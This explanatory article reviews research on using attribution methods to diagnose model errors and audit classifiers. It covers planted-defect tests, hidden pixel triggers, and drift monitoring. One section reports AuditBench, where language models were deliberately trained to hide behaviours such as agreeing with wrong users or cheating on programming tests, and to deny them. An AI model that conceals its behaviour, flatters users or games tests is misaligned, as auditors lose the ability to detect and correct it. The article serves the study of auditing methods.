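To test whether a suspected feature caused an error, a developer can change it and see whether the error disappears. A similar change elsewhere in the input should leave the error in place, because otherwise any disturbance might have corrected it. The developer also needs to know how often the model is right when the feature is present. Finally, a cause inferred from a few errors should help predict or correct other errors.

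People can easily examine a model's errors without comparing them with its correct predictions. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers that analysed samples of errors made by language-processing systems. The samples contained 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total.

Their main example is BiDAF, an older model that answers questions about Wikipedia passages. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it named John Debney, who had arranged the theme in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten specialists in their user study independently suspected that BiDAF was easily distracted by other names, dates or numbers of the same type as the answer. 192 errors fitted this description.

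BiDAF was right on 80% of questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item, and on 79% of those where the passage also contained a distractor, meaning another item of the same type. Distractors were common among the errors because they were common in all these questions, including the ones BiDAF answered correctly. A feature can appear in a large share of errors without making errors more likely.

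Distractors can still cause individual mistakes. When Wu and colleagues replaced the wrong answer in the passage with a meaningless symbol, BiDAF switched to the right answer in 48% of the 192 cases. In 29% it chose another wrong answer, usually another distractor, and in 23% it still chose the same place in the text. The 48% may overstate the role of distractors, because removing a model's first choice promotes its second, which is sometimes right. Removing wrong answers of a different type would show how often this happens.

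*EDIT* (2026) tests a method for finding the reasoning step that led a language model to give a student's work the wrong mark. On one set of history answers, rewriting the step the method identified led to the right mark in 22.0% of cases, with four attempts allowed for each. Rewriting a random step from a similar position did so in 16.6%. The method does find more influential steps than chance, but its advantage is 5.4 percentage points, about a quarter of what the 22.0% figure alone would suggest.

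### Contrastive explanations of language models

A language model's error is often spread over a long answer, so the first step is to choose two tokens to compare. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the first token where the answer goes wrong and an alternative that would have led the model back toward a correct answer. They then attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits to the tokens in the prompt and the answer so far.

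In one example, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to write a travel itinerary without commas. It began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma, where the alternative was "and". The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against adding one, although it should have. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the word did count against it.

The method applied to only 17% to 41% of failures on four benchmarks covering instructions, mathematics, programming and tasks with software tools. The other failures didn't yield a usable pair of tokens, mostly because no single replacement led to a correct answer. The attributions seemed to explain most of the usable failures on three of the benchmarks, but many of the mathematical ones remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of $1.0175^{20} \approx 1.4$ and predicted 0 instead of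 the correct digit, 1. Knowing which words influenced that prediction doesn't show how the calculation failed.

The diagnoses also depend on who makes them. Two people classified each explained failure by whether the model had given too little weight to relevant words, too much to irrelevant ones, or both. At first they agreed on only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 83% of 24 programming errors.

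Tan and colleagues tested their attributions by masking the highest-ranked tokens. In 60 failures, masking an average of 1.7 tokens was enough to stop the model from preferring the wrong token. When plain gradients ranked the tokens, it took an average of 3.7, and the test sometimes failed. This is good evidence that the highlighted words supported the error, although they did not compare this with masking random words. The model's new choice was also not necessarily right.

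But the most common diagnosis was that the model had neglected a relevant word, and masking the words that supported the error doesn't test this. For the itinerary, emphasising or repeating the instruction about commas would be a more direct test. It would also help to know how much weight the small model gives the word "commas" when it follows the instruction.

The comparison with larger models only partly fills this gap. When a larger model corrected an error, its attributions shifted towards the right token. Some of that shift is automatic, because the attributions add up to roughly the difference between the logits, which changes sign when the model corrects the error.

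### Which parameters are responsible?

An error can also be traced to the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, call their method parameter-space saliency. It starts from the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the quantity that training minimises, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. For each parameter $\theta_i$, they compute how quickly the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. They then average the sizes of these gradients over each filter:

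$$s_k = \frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i \in \alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the set of parameters in filter $k$. Filters in early layers tend to have large gradients for every image. To find the filters that are unusually important for one image, the method compares each score with the filter's average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over a validation set:

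$$\hat s_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

If a filter averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and scores 0.05 for the misclassified image, its standardised score is 3.

This is closely related to contrastive attribution. With two classes and the usual loss, $-\log p_{\text{true}}$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} = p_{\text{wrong}}\,\frac{\partial (z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{true}})}{\partial \theta_i}$$

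The method therefore measures how strongly each parameter affects the wrong class's lead over the true class. With more than two classes, the other classes also contribute in proportion to their probabilities.

Levin and colleagues report that scores are higher on average for misclassified images, and take this as a sign that the highest-scoring filters are malfunctioning. But the factor $p_{\text{wrong}}$ would produce much of this difference anyway, because it is 0.95 for a confident error and 0.05 for an equally confident correct prediction. The scores also can't be used to detect errors, because computing them requires the true label.

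### Switching filters off and retraining them

A better test is to switch the filters off. For images that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong, setting the 100 highest-scoring filters to zero reduced its confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Switching off around 30 filters corrected the most labels, but only 12% of the errors. Switching off more began to destroy information the network needed.

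The filters influenced the errors but were not necessarily faulty. Levin and colleagues ran the same test on correctly classified images, and switching off those images' highest-scoring filters reduced the model's confidence in the right answer. A filter that helps tell two breeds of dog apart may be important for both right and wrong predictions about those breeds.

They also tested whether correcting one error would correct others. For each misclassified image, they retrained only its highest-scoring filters, using a single small training step. Retraining about 150 filters, or 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these errors as retraining the whole network.

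They then looked in a separately collected set of photographs for the ten errors with the most similar filter scores. Retraining the highest-scoring filters corrected more of these errors than retraining the same number of random or low-scoring filters. The similar errors usually involved the same two classes, such as the Great Pyrenees and the kuvasz, both large white dogs. Some were photographs of beagles and basset hounds taken from above or with their legs out of view, which hid the difference in leg length.

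This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of one misclassified photograph, because the correction carried over to images not used in retraining. But the search for similar images included only errors. Retraining on a Great Pyrenees misclassified as a kuvasz might make the network predict "Great Pyrenees" more often for all large white dogs. That would correct some errors but also cause new ones on kuvasz images that the network had classified correctly. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that retraining did introduce new errors.

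### A shark, a seal and a boat

Levin and colleagues can also trace the filters' scores back to the pixels that affect them. In one photograph, ResNet-50 mistook a great white shark for a killer whale. The pixel map for the ten highest-scoring filters highlighted a seal and a boat.

The seal was an obvious possible cause of the error, since it might look like a killer whale. Masking it lowered the probability of "killer whale" but did not change the label. Masking all the most strongly highlighted areas corrected the label. Masking a person and a patch of water that the map had not highlighted made the network more confident in the wrong label.

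They also pasted the seal and the boat into 40 photographs of great white sharks that the network had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, so the seal and boat affect other pictures too, but the average rise was only 3.75%, which suggests that they rarely cause the error alone. Killer whales in the training data often appear near similar man-made structures, which may be how the network learned the association. Pasting in an unrelated object of the same size would show whether the seal and boat matter more than any other addition.

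In a larger test, Levin and colleagues masked the highlighted pixels outside the main object in many misclassified photographs. Confidence in the right class rose on average and confidence in the wrong class fell. As a control, they masked random pixels outside the object, which had no significant effect.

### A jay labelled as a heron

Instead of highlighting pixels, some methods describe the cause of an error in words. In May 2026, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, introduced one called FaithTrace. It works as follows:

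1. Collect 130 short descriptions that might be relevant to the predicted class. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name alone, and a model that can see the image writes the other 30.
2. Use the image-and-text model CLIP to find the direction in which the classifier's internal features would have to move to match each description better.
3. Measure how quickly the score of the predicted class rises in that direction.
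4. Report the descriptions with the highest values.

If $g_c$ is the score of class $c$, $z$ is the list of internal features and $\hat v_t$ is the direction for description $t$, scaled to length 1, the value is

$$\nabla_z g_c(z)^{\top}\hat v_t$$

Suppose a model has two features and the gradient of its score is (3, 1). The dot product of this gradient with a description's direction of (0.6, 0.8) is 2.6, so moving towards that description raises the score. For a direction of (−0.8, 0.6), the dot product is −1.8, so moving that way lowers the score.

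Yamauchi and colleagues tested FaithTrace on 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers, using the three highest-ranked descriptions. At most 2% of the values were negative, compared with at least 18% for two earlier methods. This is a weak test because FaithTrace chooses descriptions by the same value the test measures. A second measure moves the features in larger steps but in the same directions.

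In one error, a classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron. The earlier methods gave "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior" as explanations, while FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the background caused the error.

This is plausible, but the explanation could have been the same if something else had caused the error. A language model asked about herons is likely to mention wetlands whatever the photograph shows. The value measures whether moving the features towards "wetland habitat" would raise the heron score, which could be true even for a picture without a wetland. The method also never compares "heron" with "jay". Many jays are partly blue, so the classifier might have responded to the colour.

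Yamauchi and colleagues don't report changing the background and running the classifier again. The table shows some experiments that could separate the two explanations.

| Change to the photograph | Expected if the background caused the error | Expected if the colour did |
|---|---|---|
| Put the jay in woodland | Label changes to "jay" | Label stays "heron" |
| Put the jay in a different wetland | Label stays "heron" | Label stays "heron" |
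| Make the blue feathers grey | Label stays "heron" | Heron score falls |
| Put correctly labelled jays in a wetland | Some become "heron" | Labels stay "jay" |

The second experiment checks whether cutting out and pasting the bird is enough to change the label. The last experiment checks whether the problem occurs in other photographs. If both the background and the colour contribute to the error, changing either might correct it, so neither would be the only cause.

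Verbal descriptions may also do little more than restate the wrong label. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) slightly altered photographs of birds to fool a classifier, then used its features to predict the birds' attributes. When a painted bunting was misclassified as a herring gull, the predicted attributes changed from a red belly and blue head to a white belly and white head. These attributes fit the new label better than heatmaps did, which could look almost the same for right and wrong predictions. But the bird had not changed, and the attributes don't describe the altered pixels that caused the error.

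For ordinary errors, like the one with the jay, nobody knows the cause in advance, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) could check their diagnoses in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* because they had trained some models on data with known misleading patterns. Their method identified the pattern from a single misclassified image.

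### False alarms and misses in comment moderation

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, March 2026) used SHAP and integrated gradients to study a classifier that detects toxic comments on news websites. On 4,000 test comments, the classifier correctly flagged 196 toxic ones, missed 120 and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

The attributions suggest that false alarms often come from the model relying too much on a single word, such as a swear word or a political term. In the comments the model missed, which tended to be indirect or depend on context, the attributions were weak and spread over many words.

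These conclusions come from reading selected examples. Dhara and Sheth describe the examples as representative and say they considered the model's confidence to avoid borderline cases, but they don't give the selection rule or the number of examples. Avoiding borderline cases could have shaped the result, because a strong trigger word is a likely reason for a confident false alarm, while less confident ones may have other causes.

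The correct predictions also weaken the diagnosis. In a comment that the classifier rightly flagged, SHAP again assigned most of the attribution to a few insulting words. Relying on such words therefore produces correct flags as well as false alarms, and reducing that reliance might make the classifier miss more toxic comments. The weak attributions in missed comments are mostly to be expected, because attributions add up to the difference between the toxicity score and a baseline, and missed comments have low scores.

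For a fuller analysis, Dhara and Sheth could take each of the 118 false alarms and replace the highlighted word with a neutral one of similar meaning, then, as a control, replace a random word in the same comment instead. Doing the same with the 196 correct flags would show how many true detections depend on such words. They could also count how often the same words appear in the 3,566 harmless comments that the classifier did not flag. They ran none of these tests, so their account of the errors remains a reasonable hypothesis.

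### Finding causes by editing the prompt

Such experiments are easy to run on language models because a program can rewrite a prompt and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the process with a system called CHIVE. One language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses, then tests possible causes by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. It measures how often the behaviour occurs before and after each edit, and a separate model judges how well the results support the explanation.

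In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

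The edits changed only the names, leaving the calculation the same, and the alternative names helped show which property of the names mattered. This is much stronger evidence than an attribution that highlights "max" and "min", since a model would also have to use those names to read the script correctly.

CHIVE sometimes also checks an explanation on new prompts. In one case, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts, but never when the target language was R or JavaScript. Still, Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

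They then used these effects to test three interpretability tools. A language model was given a conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also use sparse features or one of two tools that describe a model's activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions, although they had helped in earlier tests with behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

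The tools' output usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. The predicting model had to guess the causal link from the presence of both. For edits that did change the behaviour, the output of one of the tools that produce descriptions in words included the link in only 0.6% of cases. Running the edit shows directly whether it changes the behaviour, and a complete CHIVE investigation costs only about $1 to $2.

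## How far can an audit rely on explanations?

An auditor usually has to judge a whole model rather than a single prediction. Explanations seem well suited to this, because a defect such as reliance on snow affects many predictions and should appear in many heatmaps. Researchers test this by deliberately training a model with a defect and checking whether explanations expose it.

### Four planted defects

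Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of defect. To create the first, they placed every bird in the training photographs against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. They compared each method's heatmaps with a mask covering only the background, using a similarity index that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, so their maps pointed to the background. The other two scored below 0.1.

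For the second defect, they flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared each mislabelled photograph's heatmap with one from a classifier that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps would hardly help anyone find the bad labels.

The third case used a network whose weights had been reset to random values. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, as in the 2018 test with random weights, and maps from several related methods hardly changed either.

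Finally, they gave pictures of clothing to classifiers trained on something else, such as handwritten digits. With plain gradients, the digit classifier's maps looked fairly similar to a clothing classifier's (0.70), and a person would see the outline of a shirt in both. But the pixel rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.001.

In the same study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

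| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels mostly because of its predictions. When the model relied on the background, most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the predictions in tasks where they can't judge the answers themselves.

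### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Resetting the weights also tests the explanation method. If a map stays the same after the network has lost what it learned, it can't show what was wrong with that learning. Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced this check in 2018, also proposed a second one. They trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, although it could only guess on new pictures. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but its integrated-gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit.

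Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, so a white digit on a black background stands out whatever the network has learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, without this multiplication, the method's results do change when the network's weights are randomised.

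An auditor can run both checks before looking at any heatmaps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* disputes some of the original results but still accepts that nobody should debug a model with a method that is independent of it. The outcome can depend on the task, so the auditor should run the checks on the task being audited. An explanation that passes responds to the model but may still be unfaithful to it.

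Sparse features need a similar check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to about 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which words activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few words, while features in the later layers of trained models were more varied. A clear description of a feature is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned the concept.

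### A defect the auditor doesn't know about

The researchers in the background test knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the auditor doesn't know. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class.

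To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model defective if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

The table shows how closely the heatmaps for images with a tag matched a map highlighting only the tag. The first number in each cell is for the defective model and the second for the normal one.

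| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The defective models' maps matched the tag, but the normal models' maps often matched it almost as well. For dog breeds, the gradient map matched the tag better when the model did not rely on the tag. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag could therefore reject a sound model. Some of the similarity may come from large blank areas the maps share, so these scores could understate the difference a person would see.

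If none of the auditor's images contain the tag, the maps can reveal the defect only if they look odd on ordinary images. For bone age, the similarity between the two models' maps on such images was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation, too similar to give much warning. With the other methods it was between 0.35 and 0.39, but this larger difference may not indicate a defect, because two sound networks trained from different starting points can also produce quite different maps, as Arun and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

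The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it directly. This may be because a heatmap can highlight a background without showing whether its blur, colour or content mattered.

The paper also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It gave more weight to images with the signal when the model was defective, but only if the auditor chose a test image that also contained the signal.

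In an experiment, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as before. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. Only some of the 200 learned in advance which misleading signals to look for.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
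| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad and TCAV made people somewhat more doubtful of the defective model even without a warning, so they had some use. But a median of 3 means participants were undecided, and they rejected the model only when they had both TCAV and the warning. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals.

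Another difficulty is that heatmaps are poor at showing that something is missing. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) demonstrates this with classifiers of cats and dogs. When half of the cats in the training data had a watermark, the model often mistook cats without one for dogs. Very few of the heatmaps for these errors highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. Errors on dogs with watermarks were easier to diagnose, because the strongest pixels in their heatmaps were mostly in the watermark.

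### Comparing a model with twelve normal ones

To tell whether a heatmap is unusual, an auditor needs to know how much the maps of normal models vary. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained 12 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting points. They compared these with 24 anomalous versions. If $z$ is a suspect model's map for an image, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the normal models' maps, and $d$ measures how different two maps look, the anomaly score is

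$$A = \frac{\text{average of } d(z, z_i)}{\text{average of } d(z_i, z_j)}$$

If normal maps differ from one another by 0.2 on average, and the suspect's map differs from them by 0.3, the score is 1.5. A method detects an anomalous model if the model's average score over 50 ordinary photographs is higher than every normal model's. The table shows how many anomalous models each method detected. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation. A caricature is an artificial image that exaggerates what a layer responds to in a photograph.

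| Method | Stark anomalies (10) | Hidden triggers (6) | Misleading cue (4) | Missing class or blurred faces (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The stark anomalies came from changes such as training on very noisy images. Most of them also lowered ordinary test accuracy, so an auditor with labelled images could notice them without heatmaps. The other anomalies mostly had little effect on ordinary accuracy. For example, a model with a hidden trigger works normally except on images that contain a particular pattern of pixels, which it gets wrong.

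Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for the images on which a model behaved abnormally. For hidden triggers, the four attribution methods separated images with the trigger from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94. Integrated gradients achieved this for all six models but had detected only one of them from ordinary photographs. An auditor could therefore see a clear warning in the maps only if they already had images with the trigger. For the models that had never seen a particular class, only 2 of 33 combinations of method and model had an AUROC above 0.7.

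The researchers designed these tests to be easy. Real models differ in more than their starting points, and in half of the models with hidden triggers, 30% to 50% of the training data contained the trigger. The researchers therefore consider failing a test more informative than passing one.

These results limit what an auditor can conclude when an audit finds no defect. Suppose one model in ten has a subtle defect, and the audit never flags a sound model but detects only 5 of 14 subtle defects, as integrated gradients did. A clean result would then lower the chance of a defect from 10% to 6.7%.

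### Newer planted-defect tests

Recent tests vary how strongly the model relies on the planted signal. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) inserts a coloured patch into a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set, then adds the patch to pictures of ships. The model misclassified more of these ships as the share of dog pictures with the patch grew. The method is meant to trace such errors back to the patch in the training images. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trains classifiers with a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and measures whether attributions to real concepts fall as the classifier relies more on the block. This is a stricter test than comparing a defective model with a sound one, because the explanation has to change with the degree of reliance.

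One of the most positive results comes from models that combine images and text. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much each prediction depends on the image, the text and their interaction, and flags predictions with an unusual balance. A planted marker in the image raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method flagged every error-prone image shortcut it was tested on and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, without a false alarm. However, each group started with at most 15 inputs, and even with 15 sound cases and no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%. The method also needs a set of normal predictions for comparison, and it could miss a shortcut that those predictions share.

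Other methods look for patterns across many explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds up attributions by image region and uses statistical tests to compare how three models rank the regions. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extracts the sounds that explain a classifier's decisions, uses language models to describe them, and gives people a list of recurring concepts to check. Such a list could reveal a shortcut the auditor hadn't thought of, but a person must still decide which concepts are suspicious.

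Explanations have exposed real defects as well as planted ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits using explanations have repeatedly found unexpected failures in otherwise accurate models. But successful audits don't show how many defects other audits missed, which is why planted defects are useful.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

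In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, and then trained them not to admit it. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train against confession, which gave 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

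The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target model's internals, by having another language model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

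Sparse features helped the agent little overall but sometimes gave it a useful lead. One model was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with sparse features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy. With another tool, which varied the openings of the model's answers, it succeeded in 15 of 16. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

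### Monitoring explanations after release

A model that passes an audit can become less reliable when its data change. Labels for new cases often arrive late or not at all, so some monitoring systems look for changes in the explanations instead. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, describe how to do this:

1. Compute SHAP values for held-out cases from the original data and for new cases.
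2. Train a second classifier to tell the two sets of explanations apart.
3. If its AUC is about 0.5, the model is using its features in the same way as before. A higher value signals a shift, and the classifier's weights show which features changed most.

Monitoring SHAP values can detect changes that a check of each feature separately would miss. In one test, a model predicted the product of two features that were unrelated in the original data and slightly correlated in the new data. Neither feature's distribution had changed, but the SHAP values clearly had, because one feature's SHAP value depended on the other feature. The method is also unaffected by changes in features that the model doesn't use, whereas those changes could set off a monitor of the raw data.

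Mougan and colleagues trained a model on people in California in 2014 to predict whether they commuted for more than 20 minutes. They compared its explanations with those for other US states and Puerto Rico in 2018. Puerto Rico's differed most, mainly in how the model used citizenship status. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly uses changes in SHAP values to diagnose why supply-chain forecasts are getting worse.

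A shift in explanations doesn't mean that the predictions are wrong. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two numbers, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the ranges swap in the new data, the explanations change completely, but the model still predicts the sum correctly.

A model can also become less accurate without triggering the alarm. If a new railway line halves everyone's journey to work, the commuting model will make many more mistakes. But if the features it uses stay the same, so will its predictions and explanations, and the monitor will detect no change. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such changes in the relation between features and outcomes, or predict how much accuracy will fall. Even when the alarm is justified, the second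 classifier only estimates whether a case looks new. Finding out which decisions are wrong requires labels or some other check on individual cases.

### Most flags can be false alarms

Suppose an auditor finds suspicious explanations for 60% of a model's errors and 40% of its correct predictions. If the auditor flagged every prediction with a suspicious explanation, 60% of the flagged predictions would be errors in a test with equal numbers of errors and correct predictions. That share would be far lower in use, where errors are rarer.

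If 3% of 10,000 predictions are wrong, the check flags 180 of the 300 errors and 3,880 of the 9,700 correct predictions. Only 180 of its 4,060 flags are right:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.03}{0.6 \times 0.03 + 0.4 \times 0.97} \approx 4.4\%$$

A reviewer would have to re-examine about 23 predictions for every error found, and would still miss 120 errors. For half the flagged predictions to be errors, the check could flag no more than 180 (1.9%) of the correct predictions.

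The same check is more useful where errors are common. About half of the chest X-ray classifiers' positive findings were wrong, and at that rate 60% of the check's flags would be correct. An auditor therefore needs to know the error rate among the predictions that reviewers will see.

Even the difference between 60% and 40% may come from confidence rather than the explanations. The next table divides 10,000 predictions, again with 300 errors, into four kinds and shows how a different check might perform.

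| Kind of case | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 8,880 | 20% |
| Confident and wrong | 120 | 30% |
| Unsure and correct | 820 | 60% |
| Unsure and wrong | 180 | 65% |

Overall, this check flags 51% of the errors and 23% of the correct predictions. But the difference is 10 percentage points among the confident predictions and 5 among the unsure ones. Most of the overall difference comes from flagging unsure predictions, and the model's confidence could identify those without any explanation. Among the confident predictions, 36 of the 1,812 flagged predictions are errors, or 2.0%, compared with 1.3% of all confident predictions.

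### A procedure for an audit

The evidence suggests the following procedure for an auditor who wants to know whether explanations will help catch a model's errors.

1. **Fix the method in advance.** Choose the explanation method, the output it explains and the measure of success before seeing the results. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods by removing important pixels from handwritten digits. Plain gradients came out as the most faithful when noise replaced the pixels, but a method called LRP, which had been the worst, came first when the pixels were blurred.
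2. **Test the audit itself.** Randomise the model's weights and check that the explanations change. Then plant defects in copies of the model and see whether reviewers who don't know about them can find them. Denain and Steinhardt call this counterauditing. The set should include sound models, to measure false alarms, and images without the planted signal.
3. **Sample all four kinds of case.** A random sample would contain few confident errors. In the example above, finding 100 of them would require labels for about 8,300 predictions. The auditor should also record how common each kind is, so that the results can be converted into rates for normal use.
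4. **Match right and wrong predictions.** Pair each error with a correct prediction of the same class and nearly the same confidence. Matching the class matters because some classes have both more errors and different-looking heatmaps.
5. **Hide which predictions are wrong.** Show some reviewers the input, prediction and confidence, and randomly choose others to see the explanation as well. The difference between the two groups is a fair measure of how much the explanation helps.
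6. **Report the gain over confidence.** Give its margin of error and the number of false alarms expected at the real error rate. With 100 errors and 100 matched correct predictions, a useless score will typically have an error AUROC anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.58, so a small gain needs a much larger sample.
7. **Test any suspected cause.** If the explanations point to a defect, change the suspected feature and rerun the model, with a similar change elsewhere as a control.
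8. **Repeat the test at each new site.** The chest X-ray study found that the relation between heatmaps and errors can reverse between hospitals. A shift in explanations can be a reason to collect new labels sooner, but the absence of a shift is not a reason to skip them.
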